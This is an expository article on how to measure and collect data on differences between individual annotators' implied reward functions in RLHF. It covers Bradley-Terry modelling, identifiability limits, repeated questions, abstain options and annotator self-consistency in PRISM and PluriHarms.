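# Measuring how far apart individual annotators' implied reward functions are

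## What an annotator's implied reward function is

Developers train AI chat assistants partly on human judgements. They show a person a prompt and two responses, and the person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which is a model trained to score any response. They then train the assistant to produce higher-scoring responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

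Annotators compare responses and often disagree about which is better. An annotator's implied reward function is the scoring of responses that makes their recorded choices most probable. If two annotators' functions are far apart, a single reward model will fit at least one of them badly. But part of the distance between two fitted functions is always noise, and understanding its source requires knowing how choices are turned into scores.

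### From one choice to a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on responses from many language models. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the reader should check recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. A pairwise comparison like this consists of a prompt, two responses and a choice. We can't tell from the comparison alone how strong the preference was, or whether the annotator chose the answer for the name, the extra detail or the warning.

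The usual way to turn such records into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the reward of response A to prompt x. The model assumes that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Suppose GPT-4's answer has a reward of 2 and the short answer a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the probability of choosing GPT-4's answer is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

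The Bradley-Terry formula does not specify where the randomness in annotators' answers comes from. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes two possible sources that lead to the same formula. In the first, every response has a fixed underlying value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it. Each annotator's answers are then fully determined, and the only randomness is in which annotator is drawn from the population. This gives the Bradley-Terry formula if the differences in bias between responses follow a logistic distribution. In the second, the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random. Only the second can apply to a model of one person, because no annotator is being drawn and the randomness has to come from that person's own inconsistency.

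Fitting a reward function means finding the one that makes the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. To score a candidate function, one takes the logarithm of the probability it gives each recorded choice and adds up the results. A function that gives the PRISM choice a probability of 0.73 adds −0.31 to the total, while a function with the two rewards swapped gives it 0.27 and adds −1.31. The fitted function is the one with the highest total. Fitting to everyone's choices at once produces a pooled reward model, and fitting to one annotator's choices produces that annotator's implied reward function.

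A person's choices may not fit any reward function exactly. For example, no consistent set of scores fits someone who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition for such scores to exist, which is that the log odds of the choices sum to zero around every cycle. Otherwise, the fitted function is only an approximation. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Missing Coefficients* that, for a model of this kind, the approximation depends on which comparisons the person judged. Two people who choose in the same way could therefore end up with different functions only because they judged different comparisons.

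### Turning a response into a vector

Public chatbot leaderboards can estimate a separate score for each language model because each model appears in many comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite a case with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, a response usually appears in only one comparison, so there are about half as many comparisons as responses. Separate scores for each response would therefore be very imprecise, and they couldn't be used to predict the score of a response that nobody has judged yet. Scoring responses by their features avoids these problems, because a choice between two responses then gives information about similar ones.

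Language models supply the features. A model computes a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and revises these lists layer by layer. The final layer's list for the last token is often used as the embedding, a vector that represents the prompt and response together. Liu and colleagues report that this vector has 768 entries in the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B. Individual entries rarely have a plain meaning, but texts with similar content and style tend to get similar vectors.

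A linear reward is a weighted sum of those entries. With φ(x, A) for the embedding and w for the weights,

r(x, A) = w₁φ₁(x, A) + w₂φ₂(x, A) + … = w · φ(x, A)

and the difference in reward between A and B is w · (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)). Fitting the Bradley-Terry model then becomes logistic regression on differences between embeddings, a routine calculation with a single best answer in all but degenerate cases. The idea is much older than language models: Sun and colleagues trace it to a 1973 paper by Springall.

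Suppose a reward function has two interpretable features, detail and brevity, and response A scores 3 units higher than response B on detail and 2 units lower on brevity. An annotator with a weight of 1 on detail and 0.5 on brevity has a reward difference of 3 − 1 = 2 and chooses A with probability 0.88. An annotator with the weights swapped has a difference of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and chooses A with probability 0.38. Both annotators value detail and brevity, but they differ in how much brevity they would give up for more detail.

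To build a large reward model, developers usually add a linear layer that outputs a single score to a pretrained language model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and train the whole network on the comparisons. One person's few dozen choices are too few to train billions of parameters, so most per-person methods share the features among all annotators and fit only the weights separately. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write person h's reward as w_h · φ(x, A) and first learn the features φ from many people's comparisons together. For a new person, they freeze the features and estimate only w_h. Two people's reward functions then differ only in their weights, which makes the functions easy to compare.

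### What the choices leave undetermined

The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability. The amount added can vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, because both give the same probabilities for every comparison between responses to the same prompt. A reward of 5 is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to that prompt. A common way to remove this ambiguity is to shift the rewards so that they average zero for each prompt.

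According to *ResponseRank* (2025), learned scores support meaningful comparisons only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If annotators compared poems only with poems and code only with code, and no other comparisons link the two, the fitted function will still score both a poem and a program, but the training data provide little evidence for which score should be higher.

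The size of the rewards is harder to determine. The formula can include a temperature, a number that describes how random a person's choices are, which divides the reward difference. An annotator whose rewards differ by 1, with a temperature of 1, then has the same choice probabilities as one whose rewards differ by 2, with a temperature of 2. Shen and colleagues state the general case, that multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Analysts usually set the temperature to 1, as Bierlaire notes in *Derivation of the logit model*, so the size of the weights also reflects how random the choices are. Shen and colleagues instead require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, and estimate the temperature.

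Someone swayed by factors that the model omits looks erratic to the analyst and receives small weights on everything the model includes. Economists who study how consumers and travellers choose have argued for years about how to separate this effect from real differences in taste. Researchers published several models that they claimed separate the two, but Hess and Train (2017) show in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that none of them does.

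Two annotators who would rank every response alike if both paid attention can appear to have very different reward functions if one reads carefully and the other hurries. With the temperature set to 1, the careful reader gets large weights and the hurried reader gets small ones. If some set of weights predicts every one of a person's answers correctly, no finite fit is best, because doubling those weights always makes those answers more probable. Analysts then add a penalty on large weights, so the size of the fitted weights depends on the penalty as well as on the person's answers.

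More data would not remove the dependence on assumptions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what infinitely many comparisons could reveal about a reward function. If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known temperature, their frequencies reveal how large the reward differences are. Choices without any noise reveal little more than how the options rank. Any estimate of size from the data therefore depends on an assumed pattern of mistakes, and a measure of distance between two people's reward functions has to account for size before it compares anything else.

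### Pooling, and a population split 51 to 49

A pooled reward model treats all the choices as if one imaginary person with average preferences had made them. Barreto and colleagues make this assumption explicit by taking the model's probability that A beats B to be the average of the individual annotators' probabilities.

On a subjective question, 51% of people might prefer one response and 49% the other. An assistant that always gives the majority's response leaves 49% of people dissatisfied every time. One that gives each response in proportion to its support leaves everybody dissatisfied about half the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the pooled reward difference is the natural logarithm of 0.51/0.49, or about 0.04. That is close to indifference, even though nobody in the population may be indifferent.

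When 51% of pooled choices favor the first of two responses, we can't tell from the pooled data how much an assistant would gain from knowing who is asking. If 51% of people always pick the first response and the rest always pick the second, the assistant could use that knowledge to give everyone the response they prefer. If every person picks the first response 51% of the time, it would gain nothing.

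Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this observation into a theorem. They score each annotator on each comparison by the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B, which ranges from −1 to 1, and define persistent disagreement as the variance of that score between people. An even split could come from annotators who each choose A half the time, where the variance is 0, from two equal camps with firm opposing preferences, where the variance is 1, or from annotators who had no preference but were required to choose. No number of anonymous choices can distinguish these cases.

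### Why two fitted reward functions can differ

When the data record who chose what, the reward functions fitted to two annotators may differ even though both judged the same comparisons. Inconsistent answers, too little data and a lasting difference between the two people can each cause this, and usually all three contribute.

Inconsistency alone can cause a lot of disagreement. Two annotators with exactly the same reward function, each choosing A with probability 0.73, will give opposite answers 39% of the time. Real annotators disagree this much or more. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, labelers picked the best of four texts, and the researchers agreed with them 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Labelers still disagreed significantly even when they understood the task alike and tried to be consistent.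 With enough comparisons, an annotator's inconsistent choices average out of the fitted ranking, but they still shrink the weights.

Few annotators make enough comparisons to determine their reward functions. An embedding with 4,096 entries needs 4,096 weights. Shen and colleagues prove that n comparisons directly inform at most n directions in the space of weights, so after fifty choices the fitting method's defaults still determine more than 4,000 directions. Similar comparisons add less information, so if all fifty pairs set a long response against a short one, the fitted function will mostly reflect length. Two batches of choices from the same person will give two different functions for these reasons alone.

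Lasting disagreement is the disagreement that would remain if each person answered many times. A per-person reward model could use it, but interpreting it as a difference of values requires separate evidence. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that a habitual preference for familiar formats or concise answers can fit Bradley-Terry scores yet reverse the order the same person would reach on reflection. Saravanan and colleagues cite evidence that disagreement in preference datasets often comes from underspecified tasks, response style or refusals, and they do not treat all persistent disagreement as meaningful pluralism. For example, one annotator might always take warnings like GPT-4's about checking recent sources as honesty, and another might always take them as padding, even though both care equally about getting the president's name right.

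## Collecting data that can separate noise from lasting disagreement

What the collectors recorded mostly determines whether an analyst can distinguish between inconsistent answers, too little data and lasting differences. Even a very large dataset can be insufficient for this if nobody recorded who gave each answer and nobody answered the same question twice.

### What anonymous choices leave open

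Saravanan and colleagues describe a population's answers to one question, meaning a prompt with two responses A and B. Each person has some probability of preferring A, some probability of preferring B, and some probability of having no strict preference. The last case covers ties, refusals and pairs that the person finds impossible to compare. As before, a person's score, now written m, is the probability of preferring A minus that of preferring B. Three quantities then summarise the population:

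- the average preference μ, which is the mean of m across people
- the lasting disagreement τ, which is the variance of m across people
- the missing preference α, which is the average probability of having no strict preference

Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a preference flip a fair coin when the interface forces them to choose. The share of choices for A is then (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in that formula, so anonymous choices reveal μ and only limit the other two:

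0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Each combination within these limits could occur in some population. Suppose 70% of choices favour A, so μ = 0.4. Missing preference could range from 0 to 0.6. If it is 0, lasting disagreement could range from 0, where everyone picks A 70% of the time, to 0.84, where 70% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B.

The limits are widest for an even split. Saravanan and colleagues work out how the three populations that can produce one would answer under different ways of asking:

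| Population | Anonymous choices | Same person asked twice | Abstain option offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50/50 | Answers differ half the time | Nobody abstains |
| Two equal camps with firm views | 50/50 | Answers never differ | Nobody abstains |
| Nobody has a preference | 50/50 | Answers differ half the time | Everybody abstains |

Repeated questions single out the two camps, but an analyst also needs an abstain option to separate people without a preference from random choosers. An abstain option alone isn't enough, because it can't separate random choosers from the camps.

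The fair-coin assumption is generous, because people with no preference may tend to take whichever response appears first. If they do so with probability λ, and A always appears first, the average answer becomes μ + (2λ − 1)α, and the choices are no longer enough to determine even μ. For example, if half the answers come from people without a preference, 70% of those answers go to the first response, and everyone else splits evenly, A wins 60% of the time. Randomising the order of the responses removes this bias.

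### Asking the same person twice

The amount of lasting disagreement follows from two rates that are easy to count. Write +1 for choosing A and −1 for choosing B. Two answers differ exactly when their product is −1, so for any pair of answers

P(answers differ) = (1 − average product) / 2

Take two people drawn at random. Their answers are independent and each averages μ, so the product averages μ²:

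disagreement between people = (1 − μ²) / 2

Now ask one person twice. Each answer averages that person's m, and if the two answers are independent given who the person is, their product averages m². Across the population m² averages μ² + τ, because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

disagreement with oneself = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

Subtracting gives the identity that Saravanan and colleagues prove:

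disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = τ / 2

Suppose two people answer a question differently 42% of the time, and one person asked twice answers differently 20% of the time. The gap is 0.22, and lasting disagreement is twice that, or 0.44. The 42% also implies that μ² is 0.16, which corresponds to a 70/30 split. The variance of a single answer is 1 − μ² = 0.84, so lasting disagreement accounts for about 52% of it. The other 0.40 comes from people answering inconsistently when asked again.

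The identity holds for each question, so it also holds for averages over questions if both rates come from the same questions. If the collectors repeat only the questions where the choice is closest, annotators will disagree with themselves more often than they would across the whole dataset. Comparing that rate with the disagreement between people on the whole dataset will make the estimate of lasting disagreement too low.

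Estimating τ precisely from a single question takes many repeated answers. In the example, 100 people who answer twice and another 100 who answer once would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.11, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 0.65. Averaging over questions narrows the interval, but less if the same people answer all of them.

The obvious estimator, the average product of the repeats minus the square of the average single answer, is also biased low. Saravanan and colleagues show that the size of this bias is exactly (1 − μ²)/n, where n is the number of single answers. With ten answers to the example question, the bias is 0.084, nearly a fifth of the true value. Replacing the squared average μ̂² with (nμ̂² − 1)/(n − 1) removes the bias.

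### When the second answer depends on the first

The identity requires the two answers to be independent given who is answering. Saravanan and colleagues state this as an assumption. The most obvious way it can fail is through memory, because a person who recognises the question may repeat the earlier answer to save effort or to appear consistent.

Suppose people would contradict themselves on 30% of repeated questions if they forgot their first answers, but on a third of the repeats they remember the first answer and copy it. The observed rate falls to 20%. If disagreement between people is 42%, the analyst will report a lasting disagreement of 0.44 instead of 0.24, or 52% of the variance instead of 29%. If memory is the only problem, this estimate of lasting disagreement is an upper limit.

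Other failures lower the agreement between an annotator's two rounds. People who are tired by the second round answer more erratically, and people who have changed their minds look inconsistent. A longer gap makes annotators less likely to remember their first answers but gives them more time to change their minds. The effect of a bad mood also counts as lasting if the rounds are ten minutes apart, but as noise if they are two weeks apart. Collectors should therefore report the gap, since it partly determines what "lasting" means in their dataset.

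An annotator with no preference may habitually pick whichever response comes first. If the order stays the same when the comparison is repeated, the two answers match and the habit looks like a lasting preference, but if the order always flips, the habit looks like inconsistency. Randomizing the order each time makes the two errors cancel on average.

### Offering a way to abstain

The share of people who abstain estimates α directly. This takes fewer answers than estimating lasting disagreement. If 20% of people have no preference, 100 answers give a standard error of 0.04.

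Someone who finds two responses equally good and someone who can't weigh accuracy against kindness would both press a single abstain button, so it measures only the total of the two groups. Saravanan and colleagues show that telling them apart requires separate buttons. People with a slight preference may also abstain to avoid the effort of working it out, in which case α partly measures effort.

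The two methods can be combined. If people can abstain both times and the analyst codes abstentions as 0, the covariance between first and second answers equals τ. The analyst can also check whether the same people keep abstaining, and whether frequent abstainers lean towards A or B when they do choose. Repeating a modest set of questions with an abstain option recovers all three quantities, which Saravanan and colleagues use to decide whether to average disagreement away, personalise or ask for more feedback.

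### Ratings and private taste

Some collectors ask for a rating of each response instead of a choice. The standard analysis splits a rating into parts. For person p rating item i on occasion k,

rating = overall mean + person(p) + item(i) + person-by-item(p, i) + residual(p, i, k)

The person term is how generously someone rates items in general. The item term is how much people like the item on average, which is the shared part of taste. The person-by-item term is how much more this person likes this item than the other terms predict, which is private taste. The residual is whatever would change if the same person rated the same item again. The variance of each term across people and items is its variance component.

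If every person rates every item once, each rating contains the sum of one person-by-item term and one residual, so the two can't be separated. A response two points higher than the other terms predict could reflect a lasting preference or a slip. A second rating makes it possible to separate them, because the difference between a person's two ratings of an item contains only residuals. Half of the mean square of that difference estimates the residual variance.

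Suppose the item variance is 0.6 and the person-by-item and residual variances add up to 1.0. Without repeated ratings, an analyst who treats the whole 1.0 as private taste will conclude that taste is 63% private. If the same person's repeated ratings of the same item have a mean squared difference of 1.2, the residual variance is half that, or 0.6, which leaves a variance of 0.4 for private taste. Since the item variance is also 0.6, the private share is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6), or 40%.

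Research on how people judge faces has used this approach for years. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* lists the three components needed as the stimulus, the participant and their interaction. In *Once more*, Hönekopp (2006) reported three experiments on how much private taste contributes to judgements of attractiveness relative to shared taste. He argued that experts had overstated how much people share standards of beauty because they misread Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of an average over raters.

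Alpha rises with the number of raters even if their tastes stay equally far apart. If any two raters' scores correlate at only 0.25, the average of 50 raters has an alpha of 0.94. The average is reliable but describes each individual rather badly. According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, researchers commonly report such a figure and use it to justify analysing only the average rating of each face. The same mistake is easy to make with ratings of AI responses, since a pooled reward model can be very stable and still fit most people poorly.

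Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, summarise Hönekopp as finding similar amounts of private and shared taste. Using the same method, they found that private taste was particularly strong for abstract art. A private share measured with one kind of question may not carry over to another. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that shared variance was larger when people had to answer yes or no. Shared variance was also larger than private variance for simple judgements such as masculinity, but smaller for complex ones such as trustworthiness.

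The person term is worth separating from the other sources of variance because adding a constant to all of someone's rewards leaves their choices unchanged. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Their average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31 on a five-point scale, and the annotator accounted for 29.1% of the variance from random components. Most of that 29.1% is irrelevant to which response a person would choose. The interaction between sentence and annotator accounted for another 22.9%, and the residual for 32.6%. Because each annotator rated each output only once, the residual mixes slips with lasting opinions about particular emojis for particular sentences.

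### When a model can replace repeated questions

The theorem about anonymous choices allows a person's answers to different questions to be related in any way at all. An analyst who assumes more can sometimes learn more. A common assumption is that the population consists of a few types, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, write the resulting mixture as

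P(A over B) = ω₁ P₁(A over B) + ω₂ P₂(A over B) + …

where ω₁ is the share of answers from type 1 and P₁ is that type's Bradley-Terry probability. They describe such mixtures as "notoriously difficult to analyze".

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, proved that anonymous comparisons can determine a mixture of two types if there are at least five items. Five is a natural threshold because with fewer items there are more unknowns than pairs. Five items give ten pairs and nine unknowns (four free scores for each type, plus the mixing share), while four items give six pairs and seven unknowns.

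The proof assumes exactly two types, choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model within each type, and unlimited answers about every pair. It also excludes a set of exceptional cases, including two equally large types with exactly opposite scores, which split 50/50 on every pair however strong their preferences are. Such an exact balance is unlikely, but types that come close to it will produce splits close to 50/50, and distinguishing them from annotators choosing at random will take a great many answers. The result also has limited use for reward modelling, where most responses appear in only one comparison.

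Knowing which answers came from the same person makes the problem much easier. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) studies users who belong to a few types and compare items from a common pool. For each user and item, the algorithm counts how often the item won minus how often it lost. With 100 items, each user then has 100 numbers instead of 4,950 possible comparisons, most of which are missing. The algorithm groups users with similar counts and fits one set of scores to each group. If there are about as many users as items, the number of comparisons needed from each user grows with the square of the number of types, ignoring logarithmic factors.

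An annotator ID therefore lets an analyst use different questions as partial substitutes for repeated ones. If someone keeps choosing the shorter response across fifty prompts, a lasting preference for brevity explains it better than chance. But a lasting preference will look like noise if the analyst's features miss it, whereas repeating a question would reveal it without any model of the person's reasons.

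### How many people, and how many answers from each

Collectors with a fixed budget have to choose between more annotators and more answers from each. Barreto and colleagues analyse this choice for reward models that should work for people outside the dataset. With m annotators giving n answers each, they bound the gap between a model's average loss on the data and its average loss in the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most

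(1/3m) [ g + √( g² + 18gm(W/n + V) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

Here W is the variance of each person's loss, averaged over people, and V is the variance of the average loss across people. More answers per person reduce only the contribution of W, so if m stays fixed, the bound never falls to zero, even with unlimited answers from each person.

For a fixed total of mn answers, the bound is smallest when each answer comes from a separately drawn annotator. Suppose W is 0.04, V is 0.01, and there are 10,000 answers in total. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.006 for 10,000 annotators who answer once each, and about 0.043 for 100 annotators who answer 100 times each.

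That allocation is useless for measuring one person, because a single answer can't show whether someone is consistent and leaves almost all of their weights undetermined. Even in the simplest case, a reward with one feature, the standard error of a person's weight is about 2/√n after n comparisons, assuming the two responses in each pair differ by one unit and the person is close to indifferent. That is 0.4 after 25 comparisons and 0.2 after 100.

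Having too few people is just as bad if the aim is to describe a population. If people's weights follow a normal distribution and are measured perfectly, the relative standard error of their variance is √(2/(N − 1)) for N people, which is 100% for three people, 20% for 51 and 10% for 201. Sadab and Sakhawat found a similar limit when ranking their eight models. They estimated that a reliable ranking would take 27 annotators on the same sentences, and that with three annotators no number of sentences would be enough.

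Ten thousand answers could come from 100 people giving 100 answers each or from 200 people giving 50 each. Either would be a reasonable start for measuring the distance between people, with answers to repeated questions counting toward the total.

Collectors also need to decide which questions annotators share. Disagreement between people is only observable on questions that at least two people answered, and shared questions prevent two annotators from getting different fitted reward functions merely because they judged different material. But if everyone answers the same fifty questions, the dataset covers few topics. A workable compromise is to give everyone a common set of questions, repeat some of them, and give each person a separate set that covers more prompts.

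### Choosing responses that can reveal a difference

Annotators can only reveal a preference about a trait if the candidate responses differ in that trait. If the two responses in every pair have the same level of religious content, an annotator who loves religious references and one who hates them will make the same choices, and the measured distance between their fitted reward functions will be too small.

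Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this happens with ordinary chatbot questions. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three were hand-picked to cover two opposite values and a balanced position, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. The values came from two dimensions that summarise much of the variation in the long-running international World Values Survey. One contrasts traditional values with secular and rational ones, and the other contrasts survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, with self-expression.

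People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, but answers from 21 language models did not. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they covered only 41% of people's preference scores. When the researchers independently sampled sets of four responses from a model, 15% of the sets included at least one traditional response and 30% included at least one survival response. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the responses, and it agreed with the labels on the hand-picked ones in 80 to 91% of cases. Errors of that size are still much too small to explain the gap between people and models. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably widen the range of values.

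The researchers then asked a single model to write all four responses together and make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Traditional responses now appeared in 60% of sets and survival responses in 53%, even though the researchers mentioned neither kind in the instruction.

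PRISM shows that recruiting varied people is not enough. Its annotators are demographically balanced, its conversations focus on values, and its responses come from 21 models. Participants write their own opening prompts, so the questions are realistic, but two people rarely judge the same pair of responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested whether four standard methods of steering or training a model could learn preferences along their two dimensions from PRISM's responses. All four performed poorly, and all improved substantially when the researchers replaced the original responses with negatively correlated ones.

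They built their own dataset, Community Alignment, around this finding. It has 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries, with many conversations per annotator. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, and 44% of the judgements come with a written explanation. This overlap allows disagreement between people to be counted directly, since ten annotators form 45 pairs on each question. But the dataset's researchers don't list repeated questions among its design features, and without repeated questions, only one of the two rates in the identity for lasting disagreement can be calculated.

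Varied responses also make each comparison more informative. In the one-feature example, doubling the difference between the responses halves the standard error of the weight, the same reduction as collecting four times as many comparisons. The benefit disappears once the differences are so large that every choice is obvious.

Deliberately varied responses make people disagree more often than they would over the responses an assistant normally gives, so the measured disagreement describes the chosen pairs, not everyday use. Researchers can measure both if the dataset also includes some ordinary sampled pairs and the collectors mark which pairs are which.

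### A design checklist

- Store an annotator ID with every answer, along with the question, the order in which the responses appeared, and the time.
- Give all annotators a common set of questions, and give each annotator further questions on a wider range of prompts.
- Choose the questions to repeat at random from the common set, and compute disagreement between people on those same questions.
- Put other questions between the first and second showing, leave days between them if possible, and report the gap.
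- Draw the order of the responses afresh each time, including on repeats.
- Let people abstain on at least some of the repeated questions, with separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare".
- If you collect ratings, have each person rate some of the same responses twice.
- Work out the precision you need for one person and for the population before dividing the budget. A pilot with repeats will show how inconsistent people are.
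- Check that the candidate responses differ on the features you want to measure, and include a marked sample of ordinary responses.

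## Checking how far annotators agree with themselves

To estimate lasting disagreement between annotators, an analyst must know how often people contradict themselves. Analysts can't calculate that rate from most preference datasets, because the annotators never see the same question twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two datasets for accidental repeats. A few other researchers have deliberately asked people the same question again.

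### Repeats found by accident

Annotators in PRISM scored responses on a sliding scale, recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same annotator had scored. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart. The researchers chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's own scores.

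They also report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure and the overall rate of 19.9% almost certainly describe different sets of pairs, although a median annotator's rate can also exceed the overall rate if a few consistent people contribute most of the pairs. In an appendix, the researchers vary how similar two prompts must be to count as a pair. At the main analysis's cut-off, they count 43,933 pairs, of which 24,138 (54.9%) differ by 15 points or more. The 56.4% fits this larger pool, and so does the average difference of 23.7 points that they list beside the 19.9%. If four fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by nearly 60 on average to produce that figure.

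The larger pool is a poor guide to self-consistency because it seems to require only that the prompts match, not the responses. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), four models answered each opening prompt, and the annotator scored all four answers. Someone who gave one answer 80 and another 40 was expressing a preference, as intended. Of the 136 conflicting pairs, only 65 had the same prompt and the same response, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many of the 683 pairs were exact repeats, so we can't calculate how often people contradicted themselves on them.

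Some of the exact repeats may be copies of a reply shown side by side rather than retests. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two responses sampled from the same model, and a model sometimes produces the same text twice. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 50 to identical replies accepting the user's thanks for some investment tips. That exchange is unlikely to have come up in two separate conversations, so the annotator probably saw both copies together. If so, the scores are evidence of how loosely people use a 100-point scale, but not of whether their opinions last.

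In PluriHarms, the second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues accepted looser matches and found seven pairs of similar prompts. These gave 673 pairs of ratings, of which 240, or 35.7%, were at least 15 points apart. The median annotator's rate was 36.7%.

Many of those gaps were reasonable, because four of the seven pairs differed in ways that ought to affect the rating. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps, and the average rating was 23 points higher for the second. On the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 12.5% of the ratings differed by 16 to 30 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request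 worded differently.

Wording can also shift everyone's ratings in the same direction. The first version of the reactor request had an average rating of 80, and the second had 65. Two equivalent questions about reverse-engineering an app had almost the same average, yet 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. The app questions are better evidence of individual inconsistency, because some annotators rated the first higher and others the second.

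### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types by how much they reveal about what the person wants. All the examples come from PRISM, and in each the same annotator scored the same text more than once.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task demands an answer | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
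| Constructed preference | A judgement put together on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion about the task or careless reading | A response that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, possibly an unsettled one | A response agreeing that no leader of an insurrection can be a good person scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

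The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. A non-attitude is close to what Saravanan and colleagues call missing preference, which an abstain button can measure. A constructed preference, by contrast, has some content. For example, the neutral answer about Kanye West can look balanced or evasive, and the annotator's score depends on which comes to mind first.

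Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 exact repeats as 25 non-attitudes (57%), 14 constructed preferences (32%), 4 measurement artefacts (9%) and 1 genuine preference (2%). The sample included only repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, a gap that someone with a settled preference would rarely produce. We therefore can't use these percentages to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

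The labels also depend on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the text. They classified all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but they partly based their classifications on the type of content. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores. A retest also cannot detect people who read a criterion such as "helpful" in their own way, because they may read it the same way each time.

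### Noise that leans one way

Pooling many people's answers removes errors only if the errors cancel. Suppose careful judgement would give a prompt a harm score of 55, just above the cut-off of 50 for labelling it harmful. If annotators' errors average zero, the mean of many ratings approaches 55. If half of the annotators tend to score it 13 points too low, the mean approaches 48.5 and the prompt gets the wrong label. Adding annotators with the same habits makes the wrong label more likely, because the mean gets closer to 48.5.

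The same applies to choices between two responses. Suppose people answer 30% of the comparisons without much thought, and choose the shorter response in 60% of the rest. If they pick at random when they aren't thinking much, the shorter response gets 57% of all choices, still a majority. If they instead pick the longer response in 80% of those cases, the shorter one gets only 48%.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators in PluriHarms tended to give lower harm ratings. They grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings to get an inconsistency ratio. The more inconsistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65.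 They then simulated majority votes by panels of five. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

I would not read that 18.6% as the share of labels that noise had corrupted.

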